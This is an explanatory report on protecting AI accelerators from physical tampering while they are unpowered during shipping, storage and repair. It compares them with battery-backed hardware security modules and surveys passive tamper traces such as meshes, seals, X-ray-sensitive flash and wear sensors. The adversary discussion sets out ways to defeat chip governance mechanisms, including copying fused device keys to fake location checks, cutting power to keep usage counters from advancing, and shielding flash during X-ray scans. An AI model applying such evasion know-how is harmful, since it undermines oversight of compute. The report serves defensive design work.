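# Tamper protection for AI accelerators while they are unpowered: shipping, storage and downtime

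## What is left in an AI accelerator when the power is off, and who might want to tamper with it?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. Data centres hold the most powerful ones by the thousand, and very few companies design or manufacture them. Because the supply is so concentrated, several groups of researchers have proposed governing AI partly through the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes accelerators that would report their location, count the work they do, or stop when a licence runs out. A function like this, in or around the chip, is called a governance mechanism.

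The chip's owner often has the most reason to break such a mechanism, and also has physical access to the chip. Makers of cryptographic hardware faced a similar problem decades ago. They put sensors in the casing and added circuits that erase the device's secrets when a sensor trips, and some of their devices carry a battery so that this works while unplugged. These sensors and circuits need power, which an accelerator lacks at times during shipping, storage and repair. Protection during those periods has to come from marks that last without power, a check when power returns, an added battery, or people guarding the hardware.

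### The package and the board around it

The "chip" in an AI accelerator is an assembly of several chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra has two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can expose in one shot, linked so that software treats them as a single processor. Its 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed close to the processor for speed. Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, also has two compute dies and 288 GB of a newer memory type.

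The dies and the memory sit on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that connects them. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of these chips, described the standard version in its 2022 annual report as a sheet of silicon with wiring finer than a micron. In a newer version, CoWoS-L, TSMC embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be densest. The analysis firm TechInsights found this construction when it took apart NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU, according to Semiconductor Digest. Below the interposer is the substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to a server board. A metal lid usually covers the top. The whole sealed unit is called the accelerator package.

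Several firms have usually handled an accelerator's parts before they are packaged together. According to AnandTech's *3DFabric*, different companies make the GPU die and the HBM, and the interposer can come from a third.

The package also depends on its board. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* describes an older NVIDIA accelerator on its module, where the power circuits for a 700-watt chip take up most of the area and a connector underneath joins the module to the server. Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts. Flash memory holds firmware, the low-level code that the hardware runs from start-up. A baseboard management controller, in effect a small separate computer, monitors the server over its own network. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a standard that moves this controller onto a plug-in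 card. An operator can then replace the controller without replacing the motherboard, but an intruder can remove it just as easily.

### Running, standby and unpowered

While an accelerator is running, all its defences are available. Firmware executes, counters advance, and sensors have power and can send readings to a processor.

In standby, the server is still plugged in but its main supply is off. In common server designs, a small auxiliary supply powers the management controller so that staff can start the machine remotely. Whether the accelerator package gets any power depends on the board, and NVIDIA's overview of Blackwell Ultra does not describe a standby state. The cautious assumption is that the package has no power while a neighbouring chip does. A management controller might then log that someone opened the chassis, but the accelerator could not.

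An off period is any time when the package receives no current, not even standby current. HBM is a kind of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away unless a controller keeps refreshing it, so the model weights and data in HBM are lost. The registers and fast working memory on the compute dies also lose their contents, including any temporary keys and running totals.

Fuses and antifuses keep their data without power. A fuse starts out connected and the chip blows it open, while an antifuse starts out open and a high voltage permanently connects it. The chip cannot reset either one, so they are suitable for storing an identity number or a key. Flash memory on the board also keeps its data, but a person with the right equipment can rewrite it. The usual safeguard is Secure Boot, in which the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. Someone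 could have written anything to the flash while the power was off, and the chip does not check the firmware until it next starts up.

Usage records are awkward to store because they change all the time but must survive when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues propose keeping them in monotonic counters, which can only go up and which keep their value without power. Flash memory could hold the value, but it is slow to write and wears out, so they suggest saving the count at intervals, say once an hour, and adding a capacitor that holds just enough charge for one last save when the power fails. If an intruder removes the capacitor, someone who cuts the power fifty-nine minutes after each start can use the chip for months without the saved count rising. As a partial remedy, O'Gara and colleagues mention rounding the stored value up by a fixed amount at each start. They also consider burning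 one fuse per event, which would work for rare events such as licence activations, but hardly for counting arithmetic operations on a chip that performs 15 quadrillion low-precision operations a second.

Today's data-centre accelerators probably have no battery to keep a security circuit running while the power is off, though a vendor's security documentation could show otherwise. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra overview mentions no such battery, although it lists other security features, including a trusted execution environment (a protected area of the chip for confidential work) and encrypted links between GPUs. This is weak evidence, since a product overview may not list every security feature. But O'Gara and colleagues, like Petrie and Aarne, also treat a battery as something designers would have to add. Petrie and Aarne write that, as of April 2025, NVIDIA did not claim its confidential-computing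 feature could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and a manufacturer that had built in a battery-powered tamper circuit would have had reason to claim more.

An unpowered chip computes nothing, so it cannot sense a drill, count, sign a message or erase a key. A clock without its own power supply also stops, so when power returns the chip has no internal way to distinguish a one-hour outage from a year in a warehouse. An intruder also cannot train a model on the chip while it is off.

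### Where the off periods fall

O'Gara and colleagues name reboots, shipping and shelf time as the periods without power that a battery would have to cover. A server part usually goes through more such periods than these three, though individual chips skip some stages and go through others twice.

| Stage | Who usually holds the device | Handling that looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | The foundry or a packaging firm | Bonding dies, fitting the lid, brief powered tests |
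| Board assembly | A contract manufacturer or server maker | Soldering, loading firmware, brief powered tests |
| Shipping | A freight carrier | Moving closed crates |
| Customs | A carrier or broker, with officials | Opening crates to inspect them |
| Warehouse | A distributor, the server maker or the buyer | Long storage with few visitors |
| Installation | The operator's staff or a contractor | Unpacking, mounting, connecting coolant and power |
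| Tray removal | The operator's technicians | Pulling a tray out and opening it |
| Return for repair | A carrier, then a repair depot | Taking boards apart and replacing components |
| Resale | A broker, then a new owner | Cleaning, testing, loading new firmware |

The right-hand column matters because an intruder needs an excuse for handling the hardware as well as the tools to tamper with it. Lifting the lid would cause alarm in a freight depot but is routine at a repair bench. The likely intruder also changes as custody shifts along the route, from mostly outsiders and suppliers before delivery to mostly the owner from installation onwards.

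The owner also does not have to wait for a stage in the table, because anyone who controls the power supply can turn the accelerator off whenever they like and for as long as they like. O'Gara and colleagues note in passing, while discussing attacks on licences, that powering off a chip could enable tampering with the mechanism.

### Marks, alarms and keys

*Tamper evidence* is a lasting mark of intrusion that someone can find by inspection or later measurement, such as a seal that tears when the lid is lifted. *Tamper detection* is sensing the intrusion, as it happens or at a later check. Petrie and Aarne describe a mesh of conductors around an enclosure whose electrical resistance changes if someone breaks through it. *Tamper response* is what the device then does automatically, such as blowing fuses until the chip no longer works.

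One response to tampering is *zeroization*, which means erasing secret keys so that nobody can recover them. Some commercial security modules already do this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the enclosure around an accelerator wipe the private key the chip uses to sign its claims, with permanent destruction of the chip as an option.

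That private key is the *device key*, a secret unique to one chip. *Attestation* is a statement about the chip's identity or state that the chip signs with this key, so that a distant party can check it against a public register. In a location check, for example, a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random message, and the chip signs it with the device key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back at the speed of light, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away.

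The seal is the only one of these protections that works fully without electricity. If someone cuts the mesh while the power is off, the damage remains, but no circuit checks the mesh or erases any keys until the power returns.

### What an intruder would be after

O'Gara and colleagues, following an earlier report by Onni Aarne and others, sort adversaries by how much they would spend and how much they mind being discovered. Some spend little and are very averse to getting caught. Covert and open adversaries both spend heavily, but only covert ones want to stay hidden. Petrie and Aarne give examples. A company under domestic regulation is a covert adversary, and it can involve only a few people because employees may blow the whistle. A state secretly breaking a treaty is also covert, but may have hundreds of specialists. A state that has openly left the treaty could put thousands of people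 to work. There are also thieves and spies, who want the owner's models and have no interest in the governance mechanism.

With an unpowered package in front of them, such people might have four aims.

An attacker might want to copy the device key. A key stored in fuses remains in the chip when the power is off, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's structures, are getting cheaper. With a copy of the key, the owner can defeat the location check completely by leaving an ordinary computer near the server to sign the replies and taking the accelerator anywhere. The limit on what anyone can do with an unpowered chip doesn't apply to a copied key, because the thief can use it on other hardware straight away, even if the original chip never receives power again.

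Disabling or replacing the governance mechanism is a different task, because the chip has to work afterwards. The intruder might reset a usage counter, swap the management card, or cut the connection through which a licence check throttles the processor. The difficulty is scale, since Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data may take only one compromised device, whereas escaping a licensing regime could mean modifying thousands or millions. Broadly similar work has been done on an industrial scale, however. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-centre use. Those cards had no tamper protection, so the reports are some evidence that the labour is available but little evidence that it would succeed against a guarded package.

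An intruder could instead plant a hidden change and let the device continue to its destination, in which case the victim may be the owner. Petrie and Aarne consider sabotage that introduces unpredictable errors into a rival's AI development, and compare it to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Sinanoglu and Knechtel (2026) argue that when a package combines dies from several suppliers, one untrustworthy die can carry malicious circuitry and eavesdrop on its neighbours or impersonate them. They add that the interposer may also come from an untrusted vendor. These parts are bad before assembly. Slipping one into a finished package in transit would be much harder, because someone would have to open the package, make micron-scale connections and close it again without leaving a mark. O'Gara and colleagues note that a dense package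 is difficult to alter, but also difficult to search for alterations.

The last aim is to divert the chip to a buyer or country that the rules exclude. Diversion need not involve tampering, since a chip can be diverted with its seal intact. But if the chip has a location check or needs a licence, the new holder must defeat that mechanism to make full use of the hardware. Diversion can also provide cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company facing random inspections could confine its physical attacks to a few accelerators and report them as "lost", so that no inspector would examine them.

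## How do hardware security modules guard their keys while unplugged?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that holds cryptographic keys, for uses such as signing documents and processing payments, and destroys them if someone breaks in. The best-protected HSMs are never completely off. When someone unplugs the device, its main processor stops, but a battery keeps a small alarm circuit running. The same battery keeps the most valuable keys in memory, so cutting its power to disable the alarm also erases those keys.

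### Inside the IBM 4769

The IBM 4769 is a plug-in server card about 17 centimetres long. It is validated at level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. IBM describes the card in two public documents, a security policy (IBM, 2021) and an installation manual (IBM, 2021).

The card has two boards. One holds two lithium coin cells. The other carries the working electronics in a sealed enclosure, with a mesh of thin conductors around them. A drill that enters the enclosure will probably either cut a conductor (an "open") or push two together (a "short").

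IBM's policy does not give the dimensions of the mesh, but *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the mesh on an older IBM card, the 4765. It was a flexible polymer envelope made by Gore, with conductive tracks winding back and forth on four layers. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks were at most 300 microns apart. Opaque resin covered the envelope, and the track layout varied between devices, so an intruder could not map one card and use the map on another. Immler and colleagues say that this kind of envelope has been discontinued, so the 4769 may use a different one.

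IBM calls the component that reacts to an intrusion the tamper controller. It monitors the mesh, the temperature and the supply voltages. Temperature matters because memory chips hold their contents longer after losing power if they are very cold, so an intruder could try freezing the card, removing the batteries and reading the keys before they fade.

The most important keys are in a battery-backed memory chip built for fast erasure. The tamper controller actively erases this memory rather than relying on a power cut, which would eventually clear it. According to IBM's (2023) policy for the 4770, the card's successor, the controller overwrites the memory with zeros or random values. Erasure takes less than a millisecond on both cards.

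After that the card never works again, because its start-up firmware cannot finish without the secrets in that memory. IBM's manual describes no way to recover the card, whether the cause was an attack or an accident.

The 4770 policy also shows how little data the battery has to protect. The card's private device key is stored in flash memory only in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts it is in the battery-backed memory. Once the controller wipes that short key, the copy in flash is useless. A designer could protect a much larger store of secrets in the same way without a larger battery.

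### What triggers the erasure

IBM distinguishes between soft and hard tamper events. In a soft event, the card holds itself in reset until conditions return to normal and keeps its keys. In a hard event, it erases them. The limits in the 4769 policy are as follows.

| What the card monitors | Soft event: reset, keys kept | Hard event: keys erased |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | None | Any open or short |
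| Low temperature | Below 0°C | Below -38°C |
| High temperature | Above 83°C | Above 90°C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| 3.3-volt supply | None | Above 4.2 V |
| Battery | None | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Tamper controller | None | An attempt to change its configuration |

Only the hard events matter for an unplugged card, because its main processor is already off. The 4770 policy lists the same temperature limits for erasure and labels them shipping and storage temperatures, which is good evidence that the sensors are meant to work while the card is being shipped or stored.

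The card also sets a persistent warning when someone removes it from its slot, but it erases nothing, since technicians have ordinary reasons to move a card. IBM can also issue a command that triggers the full erasure. Each command works on only one card, and nobody can create one without IBM's cooperation.

The low-battery limit makes the tamper controller act while it still has enough charge, because once the battery runs down, the circuit can no longer protect the keys. An owner who forgets to replace the batteries therefore destroys the card.

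IBM's two documents give different voltages for when that happens. The policy says the card treats its battery as dead at 2.4 volts, and the 4770 policy gives the same figure with a tolerance of 0.1 volts. The installation manual puts the level at 2.0 volts, with a low-battery warning below 2.75 volts. The manual may be giving the coin cell's own limit, since the cell's maker uses 2.0 volts as a cut-off in its data sheet, but this is a guess. An owner would be wise to assume that 2.4 volts is the real limit and to replace the cells as soon as the warning appears.

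To replace the battery cells, a technician takes the card out of the server, connects a USB cable to keep the memory powered, and checks that a green light has come on. The technician then changes the cells one at a time and puts the card back. If the cable slips while the cells are out, the keys can be lost.

### How the card proves that it arrived intact

Every 4769 leaves the factory with a device key, which lets a buyer check a card that has spent weeks with freight carriers and customs officials. The private half of the key cannot be exported from the card. IBM certifies the public half through a chain of certificates ending at IBM's root key, which anyone can use to verify the chain.

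The batteries preserve the private key during the journey. If someone drills into the enclosure, the tamper controller erases the key. When the card arrives, the buyer installs it and turns on the server. A card that has lost its secrets fails to start, which is already a warning. If the card starts, the buyer requests a signed health report, which contains the card's status, the identities of the parties that control its firmware, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the firmware. The buyer then checks the signature against the card's certificate, and the certificate against IBM's root key.

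A valid signature shows that the key still exists. A hard tamper event would have destroyed it, so the buyer can conclude that none happened between the factory and the server room. The buyer does not have to trust the carrier or have anyone watch the card in transit.

The conclusion depends on what the sensors can detect. IBM notes in the manual that the card has no X-ray sensor, so an airport scanner won't erase it. An intruder's X-ray machine wouldn't either. Anything else that stays within the limits in the table also leaves the signature valid. The buyer should also check that the card is the one IBM shipped, because a different genuine card would pass the same test.

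An accelerator with its device key in fuses could also produce a signed report, but the report would show much less. Fuses keep the key even if someone opens the package, so a valid signature after an off period is no evidence about what happened during it. The IBM signature is informative because tampering would have erased the key.

### Products that do less while unplugged

Not every HSM works like this. Some detect an intrusion while unplugged but let the owner restore the keys afterwards, and others detect intrusions only when they have external power.

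Entrust's nShield network models are separate boxes that servers reach over a network. According to Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, the lid has switches underneath and a holographic seal on top, and batteries keep the tamper detection working when the box has no power. Entrust guarantees that the batteries will last at least three years, even if the box is in storage the whole time. The box also has a battery-backed clock, so its log can show the date and time of an intrusion.

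In two of the models, the Connect XC and the 5c, the batteries share a removable tray with the fans, outside the security boundary. A technician can change the tray without setting off the alarm, but if the box is also unplugged, the technician has one hour to fit a new tray before the box registers a tamper event. An intruder who steals the batteries therefore gets an hour at most, and the alarm presumably still works during that hour.

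After a tamper event, the nShield box resets itself to its factory state. Entrust describes this reset as happening when the unit has power, so in a warehouse the battery seems to be mainly for detecting and logging the intrusion. After the reset, the owner can recover the keys from backup data and a set of administrator smart cards. This suits a bank protecting its own keys from burglars, but it would be much less useful for governing AI chips, where the owner may be the intruder and would also hold the smart cards. IBM's permanent erasure is harsher on honest owners but doesn't have this weakness.

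The battery in Thales' Luna USB HSM 7 only runs its clock. Thales' *Security in Operation* states that tamper detection is enabled when the unit is powered on, and that a dead battery has no effect on the keys. While the device is unplugged, its main physical defence is a layer of epoxy over the components that hold the keys. Thales claims that nobody can extract the keys while the device is off, which presumably rests on encryption as well as epoxy. Immler and colleagues are more pessimistic about non-volatile memory in general, and rule it out for storing a bare key because an attacker can extract the contents while the system is off.

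The Luna Backup HSM, in documentation for an older version, is somewhere in between. Its battery maintains the working copy of a master key, and removing the battery deletes that copy. But Thales' *Backup HSM Installation, Storage, and Maintenance* explains that the device rebuilds the key from stored portions as soon as the owner logs in. Thales even ships the battery separately in the packaging, so that it won't run down in a warehouse, and recommends taking it out again before long storage. So losing battery power here costs the owner a login, while on the IBM card it costs the whole device. (Some Luna models also have a transport mode for shipping, which is a separate feature.)

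A high certification level doesn't guarantee a fine mesh. Immler and colleagues examined a module from HP's Atalla line in which two covers press against the circuit board. Prying the covers apart breaks several connections. The mesh in the covers is coarse, with tracks a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart, and forms a single loop. HP obtained both level 3 and level 4 validations for the module. The only difference Immler and colleagues could see was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

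IBM's policies for the 4769 and 4770 both concern FIPS 140-2. That standard's successor, FIPS 140-3, takes most of its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Under its tamper-response rule, where a module must have circuitry that erases secrets, the circuitry has to keep working for as long as the module contains unprotected secrets, so in effect the rule applies even when the module is unplugged. A module stored unplugged with readable keys inside would therefore need a battery or equivalent. It may not need one if all its stored keys are encrypted and the key to decrypt them isn't stored there too.

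### What a coin cell can power

The alarm circuit has to run on very little current. Battery capacity is measured in milliampere-hours (mAh), and a 1,000 mAh cell can supply one milliampere for 1,000 hours. Three years is 26,280 hours, so a cell that has to last that long can supply on average

1,000 mAh ÷ 26,280 h ≈ 0.038 mA, or 38 microamperes.

The figure for IBM's type of cell is slightly lower. The manual specifies the Renata CR2477, and Renata's *CR2477N 3V Lithium Battery* (2019) gives a rated capacity of 950 mAh, which works out at 36 microamperes. The cell also loses up to 1% of its charge a year by itself at room temperature, equivalent to about one microampere, which leaves about 35. Some of the cell's charge may also be unusable, because the card erases its keys at 2.4 volts, possibly before the cell is empty.

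IBM's card has two cells. Its battery input is nominally 3 volts, the same as a single cell, so the cells are probably not in series. If they share the load, the available current doubles to about 70 microamperes. To last ten years, however, one cell could supply only about 10 microamperes.

A current of 35 microamperes at 3 volts delivers roughly a tenth of a milliwatt. Blackwell Ultra at full load draws more than ten million times as much, so no part of an accelerator's normal computing could run on that little power.

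A simple alarm can stay within the current budget for one cell if the designer is careful. Suppose a mesh has a total resistance of one million ohms (the resistances here are illustrative and not taken from any product). A steady 3 volts across it drives 3 microamperes, which is well within the budget, and a break stops the current at once. If the resistance were only 10,000 ohms, the current would be 300 microamperes, more than eight times the budget. Connecting the mesh for one millisecond in every hundred would bring the average back down to 3 microamperes, but the circuit would detect nothing during the other 99 milliseconds. Temperature changes slowly, so an occasional reading is enough, and a small memory that only has to hold its contents needs very little current.

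Precise measurement is harder to sustain on battery power. A circuit that drew 2 milliamperes continuously would stay within the cell's limit of 2.5 milliamperes but empty the cell in 20 days. The battery can therefore power a check for a broken wire much more easily than a continuous check for a tiny change in the enclosure's electrical properties. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, count this conflict between saving power and measuring sensitively among the main weaknesses of battery-backed designs. They prefer enclosure PUFs, which derive a key from the enclosure itself at power-up and need no battery.

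Sensitivity matters less for detecting a drill that cuts straight through the mesh than for detecting an intruder who slowly works around it with good tools. For cruder attacks like drilling, 35 microamperes is probably enough.

### The cost of staying armed

The most obvious drawback is that batteries run out. Immler and colleagues write that a battery rules out prolonged storage, because once it is empty the keys are lost and nobody can be sure that the enclosure hasn't been tampered with. Three years is ample for a device that goes from the factory to a server within months, but may be too short for a spare that sits in a warehouse. Someone also has to track and replace the batteries, which Immler and colleagues list as a further burden and expense.

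They also mention bulk and weight. This seems minor for a server card, since Renata's cell weighs about 8 grams. But the HP module has ten batteries, two on its carrier board and eight on an expansion card.

Temperature is a more serious restriction. The 4769 operates at ambient temperatures between 5°C and 40°C, and the older 4765 only between 10°C and 35°C. Renata rates its cell up to 85°C but asks customers to consult it about use above 70°C, which would be an awkward limit beside a hot accelerator. Supply has also been a problem. The envelopes and covers need specialised manufacturing, so a buyer may depend on a single source and has to trust it.

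Immler and colleagues point out that the erasure circuit itself may also fail when it is needed. People who ship these cards are more likely to have the opposite problem, where the circuit erases the keys even though nobody has tampered with the card. The factory has to arm the alarm before the card leaves to protect it in transit, but transport can expose the card to worse temperatures and vibration than it will ever meet in a server room.

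IBM's manual allows the card to be shipped at temperatures close to the point where it erases its keys. The permitted range is -34°C to +60°C. The card erases its keys below -38°C, but this limit has a tolerance of three degrees, so a particular card might do so at -35°C, one degree below the permitted minimum. The upper limit for erasure is at least 28 degrees above the permitted maximum. The policy also mentions the rate of temperature change as a trigger but gives no figure.

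IBM recommends shipping its hardware security module card in the original box with foam, a bag of desiccant and bags of gel that slow temperature changes. The sender should bring the gel to room temperature first. IBM recommends the same packing for a card that will travel in an aircraft's cargo hold or stay in a parked vehicle, but warns that following its guidelines does not guarantee that the card will arrive unharmed. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically send such devices by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

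Mechanical damage can have the same result. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* gives the example of accidental damage to the mesh, which triggers an unnecessary erasure and puts the device out of service. Designers can reduce the risk by making the alarm less sensitive, but it may then miss a careful intruder. Entrust says that movement and vibration do not set off the nShield's alarm.

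Someone can also easily ruin a 4769 on purpose by taking out its batteries, which are outside the sealed enclosure. This doesn't give them the keys, and for a bank with backups the loss is a nuisance. But if the keys were there to enforce rules on the card's owner, investigators would need to work out whether the owner had tried to break in or the crate had got too cold. IBM advises administrators to check which type of tamper event the card reports and compare it with other logs. That may distinguish a broken mesh from a frozen card, but it can't show whether someone froze the card on purpose.

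## What traces of intrusion can a package keep without any power?

The tamper alarm on an unplugged IBM card still works because it runs on a battery. A package without a battery has to rely on materials that stay changed after an intrusion. For example, a drill cuts a wire, a blade tears glue, or X-rays drive charge out of a memory cell. Someone can find the change months later with a microscope, or the chip can measure it when power returns.

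Most measurements used to detect intrusion must be compared with an earlier one. A resistance of 1,020 ohms can indicate intrusion only if the factory recorded a different value. The change must also last through the unpowered period and be hard for an intruder to reverse.

### Cut and altered conductors

A broken conductor is about the simplest trace. It lasts indefinitely and can be detected with a small test current. The mesh that Petrie and Aarne describe relies on such breaks. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss an enclosure that is used to derive a key and that the chip can probe again once it is running.

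An intruder can bridge a cut, though. Suppose a copper mesh has a resistance of 10,000 ohms and the repair adds one ohm. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, or 40 ohms here, so the repair has the same effect as warming the mesh by a fortieth of a degree. A test that only checks whether current flows would miss it, and so would most resistance measurements. Finer tracks make the repair harder because the intruder has to expose and join much smaller ends.

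Accelerator packages probably contain no mesh. Their interposer and substrate contain dense wiring, and a hole through it would probably break a memory link or a power connection. But the compute dies normally sit face down, with their circuits towards the interposer, so someone who comes in through the lid first reaches the bare back of the silicon, where there is no conductor to cut.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip to disable it permanently if an intrusion is detected. If the chip is unpowered during the intrusion, the antifuses can disable it only after some other trace has revealed the intrusion.

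### Lids, glue and seals

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) notes that visible marks help only if an honest party inspects the device. This is a limitation when the owner is the suspect, because the owner could find a torn seal and not report it.

Removing a package's lid tears the adhesive around its edge and disturbs the layer that carries heat from the dies to the lid. Computer enthusiasts have long removed the lids of consumer processors to improve cooling, then glued them back on. An intact-looking lid is therefore weak evidence that the package hasn't been opened, unless the maker recorded a feature of the original bond that is hard to reproduce. Operating temperature might give a further hint, since a badly refitted lid makes the chip run hotter under the same load, but a well-refitted lid might not, and the heat-conducting layer also degrades with ordinary use.

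A seal with a random pattern is harder to replace than a plain one if the maker photographs the pattern before dispatch. In *Self-powered Sensing and Time-Stamping of Tampering Events*, Mehta, Zhou and colleagues mention smart labels and nano-dots (tiny particles that form hard-to-copy patterns) among existing ways to detect tampering in the chip supply chain, but point out that neither can show when the tampering happened.

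An inspector can also look for marks inside the package. X-ray tomography builds a three-dimensional image from many X-ray pictures, and *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits* (Dogan, Alam and colleagues, 2015) states that these images can show cracked dies, separated layers and reworked bond wires. A scan detailed enough to detect counterfeits takes about two hours. The chips scanned in the study were much simpler than an accelerator, which has thousands of tiny joints under its dies instead of bond wires. One reworked joint among thousands would be much harder to see.

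### One-way indicators of heat, shock and light

Some materials change permanently once a condition passes a threshold. *TARDIS* (Rahmati, Salajegheh and colleagues, 2012) suggests putting a thermal fuse on a chip to detect heating while the chip is off. At the next start, the chip could report the tripped fuse or refuse to boot.

A thermal fuse could detect that someone has desoldered a package from its board, because common lead-free solder melts at about 217°C and no accelerator should get nearly that hot in use. Someone would have to fit or arm the fuse after the manufacturer solders the package onto the board, because that step reaches similar temperatures. Desoldering the package for an authorised repair would also trip the fuse.

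Freight companies put shock indicators on crates. These typically contain a liquid or a small part that moves when the crate takes a hard enough knock. *A Self-powered Analog Sensor-data-logging Device based on Fowler-Nordheim Dynamical Systems* (Mehta, Aono and Chakrabartty, 2020) describes an electronic equivalent, built from a pair of tiny charge stores that leak at almost the same rate. A vibration sensor is connected to one of them. When the sensor produces a voltage, that store leaks faster, and the difference between the two remains as a record. In one test, the researchers switched off the power, applied a pulse half an hour later, restored the power after another half hour, and found the trace.

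The trace fades, however. A two-minute pulse of 100 millivolts left a difference of 0.8 to 1.5 millivolts, which had dropped to 0.5 or 0.6 millivolts by the end of the three-hour experiment. For a much stronger disturbance, the researchers project that the trace would stay above the noise for about four days, which might be long enough for air freight but not for a sea voyage. The device also adds up everything it senses, so a long drive on a bad road could leave the same trace as brief drilling.

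*Attack resilient architecture to replace embedded Flash with STTRAM in homogeneous IoTs* (2016) proposes a similar indicator for magnetic attacks on small connected devices. Sensor cells in the memory array would flip if someone applied a strong magnet while the device was off, and the device would check them before starting its firmware. The cells must hold their state for longer than the expected off period. Otherwise they flip by themselves and cause a false alarm.

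Light could also show that a lid has been opened, since the space under a closed lid is dark. Engineers erased older memory chips by shining ultraviolet light through a window, and a similar memory cell under the lid would lose its contents in strong ultraviolet. But ordinary room lighting contains very little ultraviolet, and a careful intruder could work in dim red light. This idea is only theoretical for accelerators.

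### Charge lost to X-rays

Flash memory stores each bit as charge on a floating gate, a tiny conductor surrounded by insulation. X-rays let some of that charge escape, so a stored 0 can later read as a 1. An unpowered flash chip can therefore record that it was X-rayed, which an attacker might do to plan where to drill.

The radiation dose needed to cause errors in flash memory varies enormously between chips. *Impact of X-Ray Exposure on a Triple-Level-Cell NAND Flash* (Gadlage, Kay and colleagues, 2013) reported errors after 50 rad (0.5 gray), which took a few seconds in an inspection machine. *State-of-the-Art Flash Chips for Dosimetry Applications* (Kumari, Davies and colleagues, 2018) reported them from 100 rad in a chip with 20-nanometre features. *Effects of x-ray exposure on NOR and NAND flash memories* (Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2016) reported the first errors in an older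 type of flash at 25,000 to 45,000 rad, far more than the roughly 1,500 rad delivered by half an hour of ordinary inspection.

Dogan and colleagues scanned unpowered flash chips for hours without flipping any bits. However, their oldest chips became slower to erase, and several eventually failed. After nearly four hours of exposure, one took 9.5 seconds to erase instead of 3.2. Much of the difference between these studies probably comes from how densely the chips store bits, because dense cells have very little margin between charge levels.

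A few bits also go wrong without radiation. Kumari and colleagues found up to ten bad bits in each 8-kilobyte page immediately after writing, and the number can rise slightly over a few months. Normal error correction hides bad bits, so firmware would need the raw error count to detect an X-ray's effect. Estimating the dose from that count also requires knowing the type of radiation, because at 1,000 rad, X-rays produced about 120 bad bits per page and gamma rays about 17.

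Very little in an accelerator's package would record an X-ray, mainly because the flash is on the board. The fuses in the package don't store bits as charge, and the HBM is already empty. In the closest test to one on HBM, reported in SMT007 Magazine (2025), engineers X-rayed processors with DRAM mounted on the same package and then ran a memory checker. They found no errors after 350 rad, three times the DRAM maker's limit. The DRAM in these packages was exposed, and a metal lid could provide extra shielding.

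An intruder could also prevent the flash from recording anything. Dogan and colleagues covered the rest of their circuit boards with a lead sheet so that only the chip under test received a dose, and an intruder could cover the flash in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that 0.3 millimetres of copper cut the dose about twentyfold and prevented errors for nine hours. Low-energy X-rays do most of the damage, and copper absorbs them while letting enough high-energy X-rays through to form an image. If shielding failed, the intruder could copy the flash contents before the scan and write them back afterwards, which would recharge the cells.

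A designer could add a sensitive flash cell inside the package as a radiation marker, but X-ray screening during ordinary shipping might set it off. According to I-Connect007, customs agencies and parcel services X-ray virtually all cargo. Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* recommend an X-ray dose limit of 15 rad for two of its programmable chip families, because higher doses increase the risk of failed programming and lost data.

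### Wear from unauthorised use

Someone who powers the chip during a supposed off period leaves a trace in its transistors, which slow down slightly as they age under voltage and heat. Engineers can measure this slowdown with a ring oscillator, a loop of an odd number of inverters that switches continuously at a rate set by their delays. A typical wear sensor contains two such loops. One runs whenever the chip has power, while the other stays off except during measurements, so the gap between their speeds grows with use.

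On-chip sensors for recycled chips were originally meant to catch dealers who sell used chips as new, and *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) cites two lightweight designs. Years of earlier use should be fairly easy to detect. An hour on an intruder's test bench might be enough to extract a key, but it probably wouldn't be detectable, especially since part of the slowdown caused by use recovers when the voltage is off.

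Factory testing also wears the chip, so the maker would have to record the gap when the chip ships. After installation, an investigator would have to compare the wear with the hours the owner reported, allowing for temperature and workload, which also affect wear. A wear sensor might therefore reveal an accelerator that ran for months in a secret data centre while its owner claimed it was in storage, but it would be poor at detecting short, unauthorised runs on a machine already in regular use.

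X-rays can affect a wear sensor's reading. In the older of the two programmable chip types that Dogan and colleagues tested, long scans made the ring oscillators slightly faster, whereas wear slows them. The change was insignificant in the first four hours. Both ring oscillators in a wear sensor would also receive about the same dose, so most of the effect should cancel out.

### Clocks that work without power

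Knowing when an intrusion happened would help identify the intruder, because the device changes hands several times on its way to a data centre. An ordinary clock stops without power, so several research groups have built clocks from memory that loses its contents at a predictable rate.

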